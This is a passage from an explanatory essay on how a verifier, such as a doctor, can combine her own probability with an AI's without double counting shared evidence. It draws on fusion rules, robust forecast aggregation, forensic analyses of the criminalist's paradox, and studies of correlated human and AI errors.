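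The guarantee doesn't fully carry over to the probability of a claim. A normal estimate is conservative if its stated variance is at least as large as its actual error, but a probability has no separate statement of its error. *On conservative fusion of information with unknown non-Gaussian dependence* (Bailey, Julier and Agamennoni, 2012) examines what "conservative" could mean for other distributions, considering how a rule counts common information and what role entropy, a measure of uncertainty, should play. According to *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019), a strong general definition can't guarantee that a combination is conservative, and only a weaker one can.

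In the art dealer's case, averaging leaves him at 73% when the right answer is 27%. Both probabilities have the same entropy, since each is 23 points from 50%, so he can't use entropy to tell which is right.

Averaging also loses information if the overlap is zero. The doctor stays at 80% when she should be at 94%. For two parties with a capability of 1 and no shared evidence, averaging gives a log loss of 0.41 instead of 0.36, which is still much better than the 0.49 she would score by ignoring the AI. With an even prior and equal weights, averaging makes her yes-or-no answers no less accurate.

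Taylor and Bishop proposed a family of less conservative rules, which Shao and colleagues describe as intended to come closer to the Bayesian answer while still avoiding double counting. The rules use functions, such as the harmonic mean, for which multiplying both inputs by the same factor multiplies the output by that factor. Shared evidence multiplies both parties' probabilities by the same factor, so these rules count it once. For reports of 80% and 60%, taking the harmonic mean for "true" and for "false" and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives 72% for "true", while averaging the log-odds gives 71%.

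If two reports are identical, each of these rules returns the same probability, so two reports of 80% give 80%. A rule that is safe against complete overlap has to do this, because identical reports might be based on the same evidence.

### Assigning a probability to each amount of overlap

The doctor can assign a probability to each possible value of λ instead of guessing one, calculate the correct answer for each value, and take the average weighted by those probabilities. If she thought there was a 70% chance that the AI had used all her evidence and a 30% chance that it had used none, she would get 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 94%, or about 84%.

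But she should first update those chances on the reports themselves, because parties who share more evidence tend to give closer figures. In the model that Kong and colleagues use, if the verifier and the AI both have capability V and their overlap is λ, the difference between their log-odds has mean zero and variance 4V(1 − λ). When V is 1, the variance is 4 with no overlap and 0.4 with an overlap of 0.9.

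Suppose the doctor starts by giving equal chances to overlaps of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows how the AI's report changes them.

| Overlap share | Chance before the report | Chance if the AI reports 80% | Chance if the AI reports 40% | Right answer for two reports of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 51% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 26% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 55% | 4% | 81% |

Averaging the right answers, weighted by the updated chances, gives 85%, whereas she would have reached 87% with the original chances. Agreement still makes her more confident, but by less, because it also suggests that the AI used her evidence.

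An exact match can be very strong evidence of overlap. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the AI had all her evidence and nothing else, or that it had only separate evidence. The AI would always match her 80% if it had the same evidence, but only about once in 70 times, to the nearest percentage point, if its evidence was separate. The match therefore raises the chance of complete overlap from 50% to nearly 99%, and she should stay at 80%. If both round to the nearest 10%, a match by chance happens about once in seven times, and she should raise her probability to 82%.

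Engineers have tried the same approach. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Weng and Djurić, 2013) puts a prior distribution on the unknown correlation between two sensors' estimates and averages over it. This method beat covariance intersection in simulations, but it lacks covariance intersection's guarantee against overconfidence, since a poor prior can produce an overconfident answer. The doctor also has to know both capabilities, and a close match may come from a shared mistake.

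### Preparing for the worst case

Economists have looked for rules that limit the damage without assigning probabilities to the overlap. Their results depend on what they try to protect.

In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) look for the rule for combining two forecasts that minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the extra squared error compared with an expert who has all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related. The person combining the forecasts sees only the forecasts and doesn't know the prior. If the evidence behind the two forecasts can be dependent in any way, no rule guarantees less regret than ignoring both forecasts and answering 50%, which has a regret of at most 0.25.

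Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the claim is that the coins landed differently. Each person has to report a probability of 50%, although their two results together would show whether the claim is true. Someone who sees only the two reports can't tell whether it is.

Arieli and colleagues get much better guarantees by considering only some kinds of dependence. If one party has all of the other's evidence, but the verifier doesn't know which party that is, the best rule weights each probability q by 1/(q(1 − q)). The weights differ by less than this formula gives when the forecasts are more than 40 percentage points apart. More extreme forecasts get more weight, so 80% and 60% combine to 72%. The regret is at most 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for a simple average and at least 0.071 for always following the more extreme forecast.

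If the evidence is instead conditionally independent and only the prior is unknown, they suggest using the average of the two forecasts as the prior in naive combination. This rule has a regret of at most 0.0260. The two rules make opposite assumptions about overlap, yet they are algebraically identical for forecasts within 40 points of each other, and both match the harmonic mean rule. Both rules combine two reports of 80% into 80%. A doctor who knows that the prior is 50% and the evidence is separate should use neither, because she can correctly reach 94%.

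Later work has mostly improved the guarantee for independent evidence. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) treats the problem as a game against nature and computes a rule that almost reaches the theoretical minimum. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a simple formula that multiplies each log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results. The formula combines two reports of 80% into 83.5%, the same result an equally capable verifier would get by guessing an overlap of 0.71.

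Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinician who combines an AI's risk score with a specialist's judgment, and note that the two may share data. They suggest that weights below 1 can correct for this overlap as well as for counting the prior twice. But they guarantee a regret of at most 0.0255 only when the evidence is conditionally independent. They confirm that no method does better than answering 50% when the dependence is unrestricted.

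### Using only the better source

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, maximize the payoff that a decision maker can be sure of when she understands each source by itself but not how the sources are correlated. For a claim that is either true or false and a choice between two actions, the best strategy is to use the better source and ignore the rest.

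In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Averaged over all patients, treating everyone with a cough is worth 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

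Someone who assumed that the symptoms were conditionally independent would treat every patient except those with a fever and no cough. This earns 8.75 if the assumption is right, but only 7.5 in the worst case. Using the cough alone earns 8.5 in every case, so combining the symptoms risks losing 1 to gain 0.25.

Choosing the better source means choosing it in advance by its general accuracy, not picking whichever report is more extreme. The result also holds only when there are two actions to choose between. If a second treatment helps flu patients and harms Covid patients by the same amounts, the best strategy uses the cough to decide on the first treatment and the fever to decide on the second. This guarantees 17, while either symptom alone guarantees 15.

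When both sources recommend the same action, at least one of the best worst-case strategies follows that recommendation. Suppose the doctor gives a drug only above 90%, and her own probability and the AI's are both 80%. This strategy withholds the drug, although naively combining the two probabilities would have her give it. de Oliveira and colleagues also show that knowing any correlation comes from a common source doesn't help, because a common source can produce every possible correlation. In 2025, Arieli, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi studied a variant of this model with equally informative sources. They found that following one source chosen at random is best both for protecting the payoff and for limiting regret.

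Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin take a middle course, which de Oliveira and colleagues describe as limiting the possible correlation and considering the worst case after the reports have arrived. In a simple version, the doctor might assume that dependence changes the naive odds of 16 by a factor of no more than 4 in either direction. The odds then lie between 4 and 64, which correspond to probabilities of 80% and 98%, and she would use whichever end is worse for the action she is considering. Chen and colleagues summarize separate work in which Levy and Razin look for the information structure that makes the observed forecasts most likely and use it to combine them.

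### Learning from past pairs of reports

A doctor who never learns her patients' outcomes can still use a record of past reports. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) assume only that each forecaster is calibrated and that the decision maker knows how often each pair of forecasts occurs.

In their example, a period is divided into three equal parts. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/3 in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. Another gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the other two. Both are calibrated, so it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first part, and likewise in the last. The first forecaster's calibration also means that it rains on one third of the days in the first two parts combined, and the rain in the first part already makes up that total. So it never rains in the middle part, when both forecasters say 1/3.

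The same reasoning can narrow the doctor's range. Suppose she and the AI each report either 80% or 20%, equally often, and both are calibrated. If they agree on 68% of patients, as they would with separate evidence, the probability when both report 80% must be between 88% and 100%. If they agree on 90% of patients, it must be between 78% and 89%. Guo and colleagues choose the action with the best guaranteed payoff across such a range. The method needs many past reports that follow the same pattern as the new ones, so the record no longer applies if the hospital changes what the AI reads.

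### Which mistake costs more?

| What the doctor knows | Method | Answer for 80% and 80% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her findings favour the disease | Limits | 80% to 94% | No single figure |
| Roughly how much evidence is shared | Guess of 0.5 | 86% | Wrong confidence if the guess is wrong |
| How likely each amount of overlap is | Average over overlaps | 85% in the example | Needs both capabilities |
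| Nothing about the overlap | Average of log-odds | 80% | Too little weight on separate evidence |
| The evidence is separate, but not the prior | Weights of 0.585 | 84% | No guarantee if evidence overlaps |
| Which source is better | Better source alone | 80% | Ignores the other source |

Often she doesn't need to choose between these methods, because they all lead to the same decision. Every answer in the table leads to treatment if her threshold is 50%, and none does if it is 95%. The overlap matters only if her threshold is between 80% and 94%.

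Suppose the threshold is 90%, which means that treating a healthy patient is nine times as bad as leaving an ill one untreated. If the AI had all her evidence, 20 out of 100 patients like this one are healthy, so treating everyone does 180 units of harm and treating nobody does 80. If the AI had none of her evidence, only about 6 are healthy, so treating everyone does 53 units of harm and treating nobody does 94. Wrongly assuming separate evidence therefore causes 100 units of avoidable harm, and wrongly assuming complete overlap causes 41. She should treat only if she is at least 71% sure that the evidence is separate. If the threshold were 82%, she would need to be only 14% sure.

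## Is it better to keep the verifier's evidence from the AI?

A doctor who can decide what the AI reads must choose between an accurate report and one that is easy to combine with her own evidence. An AI that has both her test result and the old records can report a probability based on all the evidence. If it has only the records, its report is less accurate, but she can combine it with her test result without counting anything twice.

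### A drug that changes what the test means

Keeping the test from the AI is harmful if the records contain something that changes what the test means. Suppose they show that the patient takes a drug that often causes false positives. The drug is equally common among ill and healthy patients, so taking it is not by itself evidence about the disease. But among patients who take it, the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 9. The correct probability of disease is 18%.

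The doctor doesn't know about the drug, so she estimates a probability of 50%. An AI that sees the records but not the test reports the prior of 10%, and combining that with her estimate leaves her at 50%. Neither can connect the drug to the test result, because each knows about only one of them. An AI that sees both the test and the records reports 18%.

The table compares this case with the original one, in which the records contain the note, and with the case in which the patient also tells the doctor about a symptom that never reaches the file.

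| Evidence besides the test | Right answer | AI lacks the test, doctor combines | AI has the test, doctor adopts its report | AI has the test, doctor combines naively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 67% | 67% | 67% | 95% |
| Drug | 18% | 50% | 18% | 67% |
| Note and symptom | 86% | 86% | 67% | 98% |

Giving the AI the test is better in the drug case if the doctor adopts the report. A separate opinion is better when she knows of a symptom that the AI doesn't. In the original case both methods work, but the separate opinion is safer because she doesn't have to recognize any overlap. The Danish physicians counted the dipstick again even though they knew the AI had used it, so a hospital can't assume that doctors will adopt a report as it is.

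### The criminalist's paradox

Forensic scientists face the same choice when they decide how much an analyst should know about a case. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes a fingerprint examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's finger. The examiner then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. The confession makes a match more probable, so the examiner is more likely to be right. But the jury hears both the confession and the reported match, so it counts the confession twice. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox. Analysts who use other evidence in the case may be right more often and yet make a just verdict less likely.

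An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 suspects each say whether they touched a weapon. The half who touched it are guilty and the rest are innocent, and 90% of each group tell the truth. An examiner who knows nothing about these statements judges the prints correctly 80% of the time. The court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95%, so it needs both an admission and a match. Together these give odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. The court convicts 370 people, 10 of whom are innocent.

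If the examiner instead agrees with whatever each suspect said, the examiner's accuracy rises to 90%. A court that still treats the match as separate evidence will convict all 500 people who admitted touching the weapon, 50 of them wrongly. A court that knew what the examiner had done would rely on the admissions alone, which support only a 90% probability of guilt, and would convict nobody.

Thompson also describes the real case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim had identified him, and a DNA analyst had reported that he could not be excluded as a source of the sample. The victim knew about the DNA evidence when she testified, and the analyst knew about the identification before running the test. Later DNA testing cleared him. Thompson thinks that each piece of faulty evidence had reinforced the other.

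### Objections to keeping analysts in the dark

Some forensic scientists have told Thompson that people of integrity can disregard what they know about a case. Thompson replies that people can't observe what influences their own judgments. In one study, shoppers who compared four pairs of socks tended to prefer whichever pair was on the far right, but denied that its position had mattered. Christian and Mazor found a similar problem in language models when they told GPT-4.1 to ignore a person's race and gender.

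Another objection is that nobody would want a doctor to diagnose a patient without knowing the medical history. Thompson answers that how much someone should know depends on whether they make the final decision. The doctor makes the diagnosis, so she should use everything, but a forensic scientist supplies evidence to a judge or jury, as a laboratory technician does to a doctor. In one study, specialists who read heart scans gave many more false positives when they also knew the patient's clinical details. By the same reasoning, an AI that makes the decision itself should have all the evidence, while an AI that advises a verifier may be more useful if it doesn't see the verifier's evidence.

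Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, use the paradox to challenge the principle that people should use all the relevant evidence they have when they judge a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended this principle, pointing out that everyone would fault a judge for disregarding relevant facts. Sikorski and Gebharter imagine a fingerprint expert who has a poor print and a DNA result from the same print. The print alone doesn't justify reporting a match, but together with the DNA result it does. The principle requires her to use the DNA result, but good forensic practice forbids it.

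Some researchers side with the principle here, citing an experiment which suggests that fingerprint experts can become more reliable when they know the DNA result. Sikorski and Gebharter quote a reply by the psychologist Jeff Kukucka, who notes that someone with no training could also be fairly accurate by copying the DNA result. It would be absurd to give that person's opinion any independent value.

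Sikorski and Gebharter don't want to abandon the principle. They suggest that an expert who follows a defined procedure should use all the evidence relevant to that procedure, while a judge, who has no such procedure, should use all the evidence available. They acknowledge that nobody has tested in real trials whether an analyst's extra knowledge leads to worse verdicts, though a simulation suggests it can.

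A defender could reply that the principle is about what the expert should believe, not what she should tell the court. The DNA can lead her to believe that the prints match, and she can still report only how strongly the prints themselves support a match. An AI could do the same if the verifier asked for the strength of particular evidence instead of a final probability.

### Which facts does the analyst need?

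An analyst who knows too little may answer the wrong question. Thompson cites cases in which laboratories ran useless or even harmful tests because they misunderstood the facts. Many forensic scientists therefore follow the relevance principle, which says that an analyst should use only information that affects how probable the physical evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or if it is false. For example, an AI that reads X-rays should know whether the patient was lying down, because that changes the image, but it doesn't need to know that a blood test was positive.

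In the drug case, the doctor is the one who lacks relevant information. The drug changes how often healthy patients test positive, so anyone who interprets the test needs to know about it. If the hospital wants to keep her test from the AI, it could have the software warn her about drugs that affect the test.

Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) point out in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* that even relevant information can lead to double counting. Suppose a DNA expert learns that a sample was contaminated and becomes less confident that the suspect left it. If the court also hears about the contamination, it may discount the expert's conclusion a second time.

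Gebharter and Sikorski propose that when a court treats every item as separate evidence, the expert should use no additional information that the court also has. If the court understands how the items are connected, they would let the expert consider contamination. Contamination bears on guilt only by affecting how likely it is that the suspect left the DNA, so a court that has the expert's answer to that question should give contamination no further weight. But the expert should leave motive to the court, because motive bears on guilt directly.

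The looser rule allows more accurate reports, but it depends on the court not discounting twice. Gebharter and Sikorski think a crash course in causal reasoning could teach courts to avoid this. The Danish survey suggests that being told about the connection may not be enough.

### Revealing the evidence in stages

Thompson describes two ways to give analysts the facts they need without exposing them to everything. A laboratory can appoint a case manager, who knows the whole case, decides which tests to run and passes on only the relevant facts. Or it can use sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which a DNA analyst receives information. The analyst first examines the crime scene sample and records which genetic profiles could have contributed to it. The analyst then sees the profiles of expected contributors, such as the victim, and updates the record. The analyst sees the suspect's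 profile only after that.

The doctor can use the same approach. She asks the AI for a probability without showing it her test result, and saves the answer. She then calculates what the probability should become if the test and the records are separate evidence. Finally, she reveals the result and asks again. The evidence-withholding test uses the same two questions, but here she is looking for a connection between her evidence and the AI's.

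| The records contain | AI's report without the test | Expected report with the test | AI's report with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 18% | 67% | 67% |
| Drug | 10% | 50% | 18% |

In the drug case, the gap between 50% and 18% is a warning that the old records may have changed the meaning of the test. The AI might instead give the test less weight than she does, so she should also ask it about a patient with a positive test and no old records. If the AI then reports 50%, something in the records must have changed what the test means, and she can ask what it was. Staged disclosure therefore gives her a separate opinion and still lets her see how the records affect the test.

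She could also ask the AI for a likelihood ratio instead of a probability. A likelihood ratio leaves out the prior, so she can't count it twice. Unlike a categorical answer, it also lets her own evidence change the conclusion. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, criticize an international forensic standard for endorsing categorical conclusions, which rest on an examiner's judgment that the observations would be impossible under any other explanation. That judgment amounts to an infinite likelihood ratio, which no other evidence could outweigh.

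For the note, the AI should give a ratio of 2 whether or not it knows about the test. For the drug, the right ratio depends on what the doctor already knows. By itself the drug has a ratio of 1, but among patients who tested positive it is 4.5 times as common in the healthy as in the ill, so its ratio for the doctor is 2/9. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 1 by 2/9 gives the correct probability, 18%. So an AI sometimes needs to see the verifier's evidence to report only the information she lacks.

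Language models often give poor answers when asked for a likelihood ratio directly. The doctor can instead ask for one probability based on the test alone and another based on the test and the records, convert both to odds, and divide the second by the first. In the drug case, she divides odds of 2/9 by odds of 1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2/9. It is less clear how experts should present such conclusions, and Thompson (2018) calls for more empirical research on the options for forensic scientists.

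### When is using an AI guaranteed to help?

A verifier may not know how accurate an AI is on a new kind of question. Byun and Wilder ask when she can still be sure of benefiting from it. They look for a way of using the AI's estimates that never does worse than ignoring them, however accurate the AI is, and does better in at least one case. In their main model, the verifier and the AI both estimate a quantity with normally distributed errors. She knows how accurate her own estimates are and how closely the AI's estimates follow hers, but not how accurate the AI's estimates are.

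Such a method exists if the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth, and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors may be positively correlated, their condition for squared error is

γ < δ × u

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and u is the share of the variation in the verifier's estimates that comes from error. For example, if δ is 0.4 and u is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2. A more accurate verifier has a smaller u, so she can tolerate less correlation. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the AI helped only when the human's estimates were noisier than its own.

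If the verifier knew how the AI's estimates related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Her uncertainty about this relationship is therefore a reason to keep their evidence separate. Withholding her evidence from the AI removes one source of correlated errors, but she and the AI may still make the same mistakes.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two datasets. In the first, GPT-5 answered 181 forecasting questions from ForecastBench, for which they had 7,383 human forecasts. In the second, the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's.

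| Prompt | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | Not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | Not tested |
| Deliberately oppose typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |

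Only deliberate opposition changed the correlation much. On the survey experiments, it raised the squared error of the AI's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351. The best predictor based on human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524. Adding the AI's ordinary predictions lowered this to 0.00510, and adding its contrary ones lowered it to 0.00490. So a less accurate report can improve human forecasts more than an accurate one, although the gain was small.

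The ForecastBench result needs more caution because its correlation of 0.963 may not be typical. The forecasts in this sample were evidently often on the wrong side. The human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by always answering 50%, and telling GPT-5 to oppose typical forecasters cut its error by more than half. The experiment shows that prompts are an unreliable way to separate errors, but because no prompt removed information, it doesn't measure how much deleting shared evidence would help.

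### Separate judgments and a second human

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a human and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human who has seen neither answer decides.

They calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

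| Task | AI's accuracy | Gain over AI advice (points) | Cases needing a second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
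| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

Separate judgments did better in all ten datasets. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval: 3.73 to 5.27), though in four of them the interval for the gain included zero.

The gain came from how each method resolved disagreements. When the AI was right and the first human was wrong, the second human chose the AI's answer 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first human was right, the second human did worse, rejecting the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people with advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so using a second human gained more correct answers than it lost.

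Separate judgments do not always do better. Some datasets included versions in which the AI explained its advice. In 16 comparisons with those versions, separate judgments did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, which people without AI identified only 51% of the time, so a second human was close to guessing and couldn't settle a disagreement well.

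The separate procedure also had extra labour in this comparison, because it included help from a second person, which those who received advice never had. And the humans and the AI judged the same photographs, videos and reviews, so only their judgments were separate. If a misleading feature of a skin lesion fools both the dermatologist and the AI, they agree and nobody else looks at it. These results are a good reason for the doctor to record her own judgment before she sees the AI's, but they don't show that she should remove her test from its prompt.

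### Two designs for a hospital

Huang and colleagues, who ran the Danish survey, propose two designs that don't require doctors to correct for overlap. In one, the AI uses every signal and the doctor sees only its result. In the other, the AI reports only information the doctor lacks.

For the AI to take everything into account, it must receive all the evidence, including what the patient says in the consulting room. It must also weigh the evidence well, since the doctor will adopt its report. This design handles the drug case correctly, but the doctor would no longer see the dipstick or test result separately. Most of the Danish physicians considered it important to see that result, and without it the doctor couldn't notice that the AI had overlooked it. A hospital would need to check regularly, on cases with known answers, that the AI responds to each kind of evidence.

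An AI that reports only what the doctor lacks needs an up-to-date record of what she has. If she reads the note in the old records, the AI must stop including it. She can still use evidence that is hard to type into a computer, and she can weigh her own test as she thinks best. But someone has to combine her evidence with the AI's. The software could do this by asking for her probability and multiplying her odds by the ratio from the records. In the drug case, she would enter 50%, and the screen would show 18% and the name of the drug.
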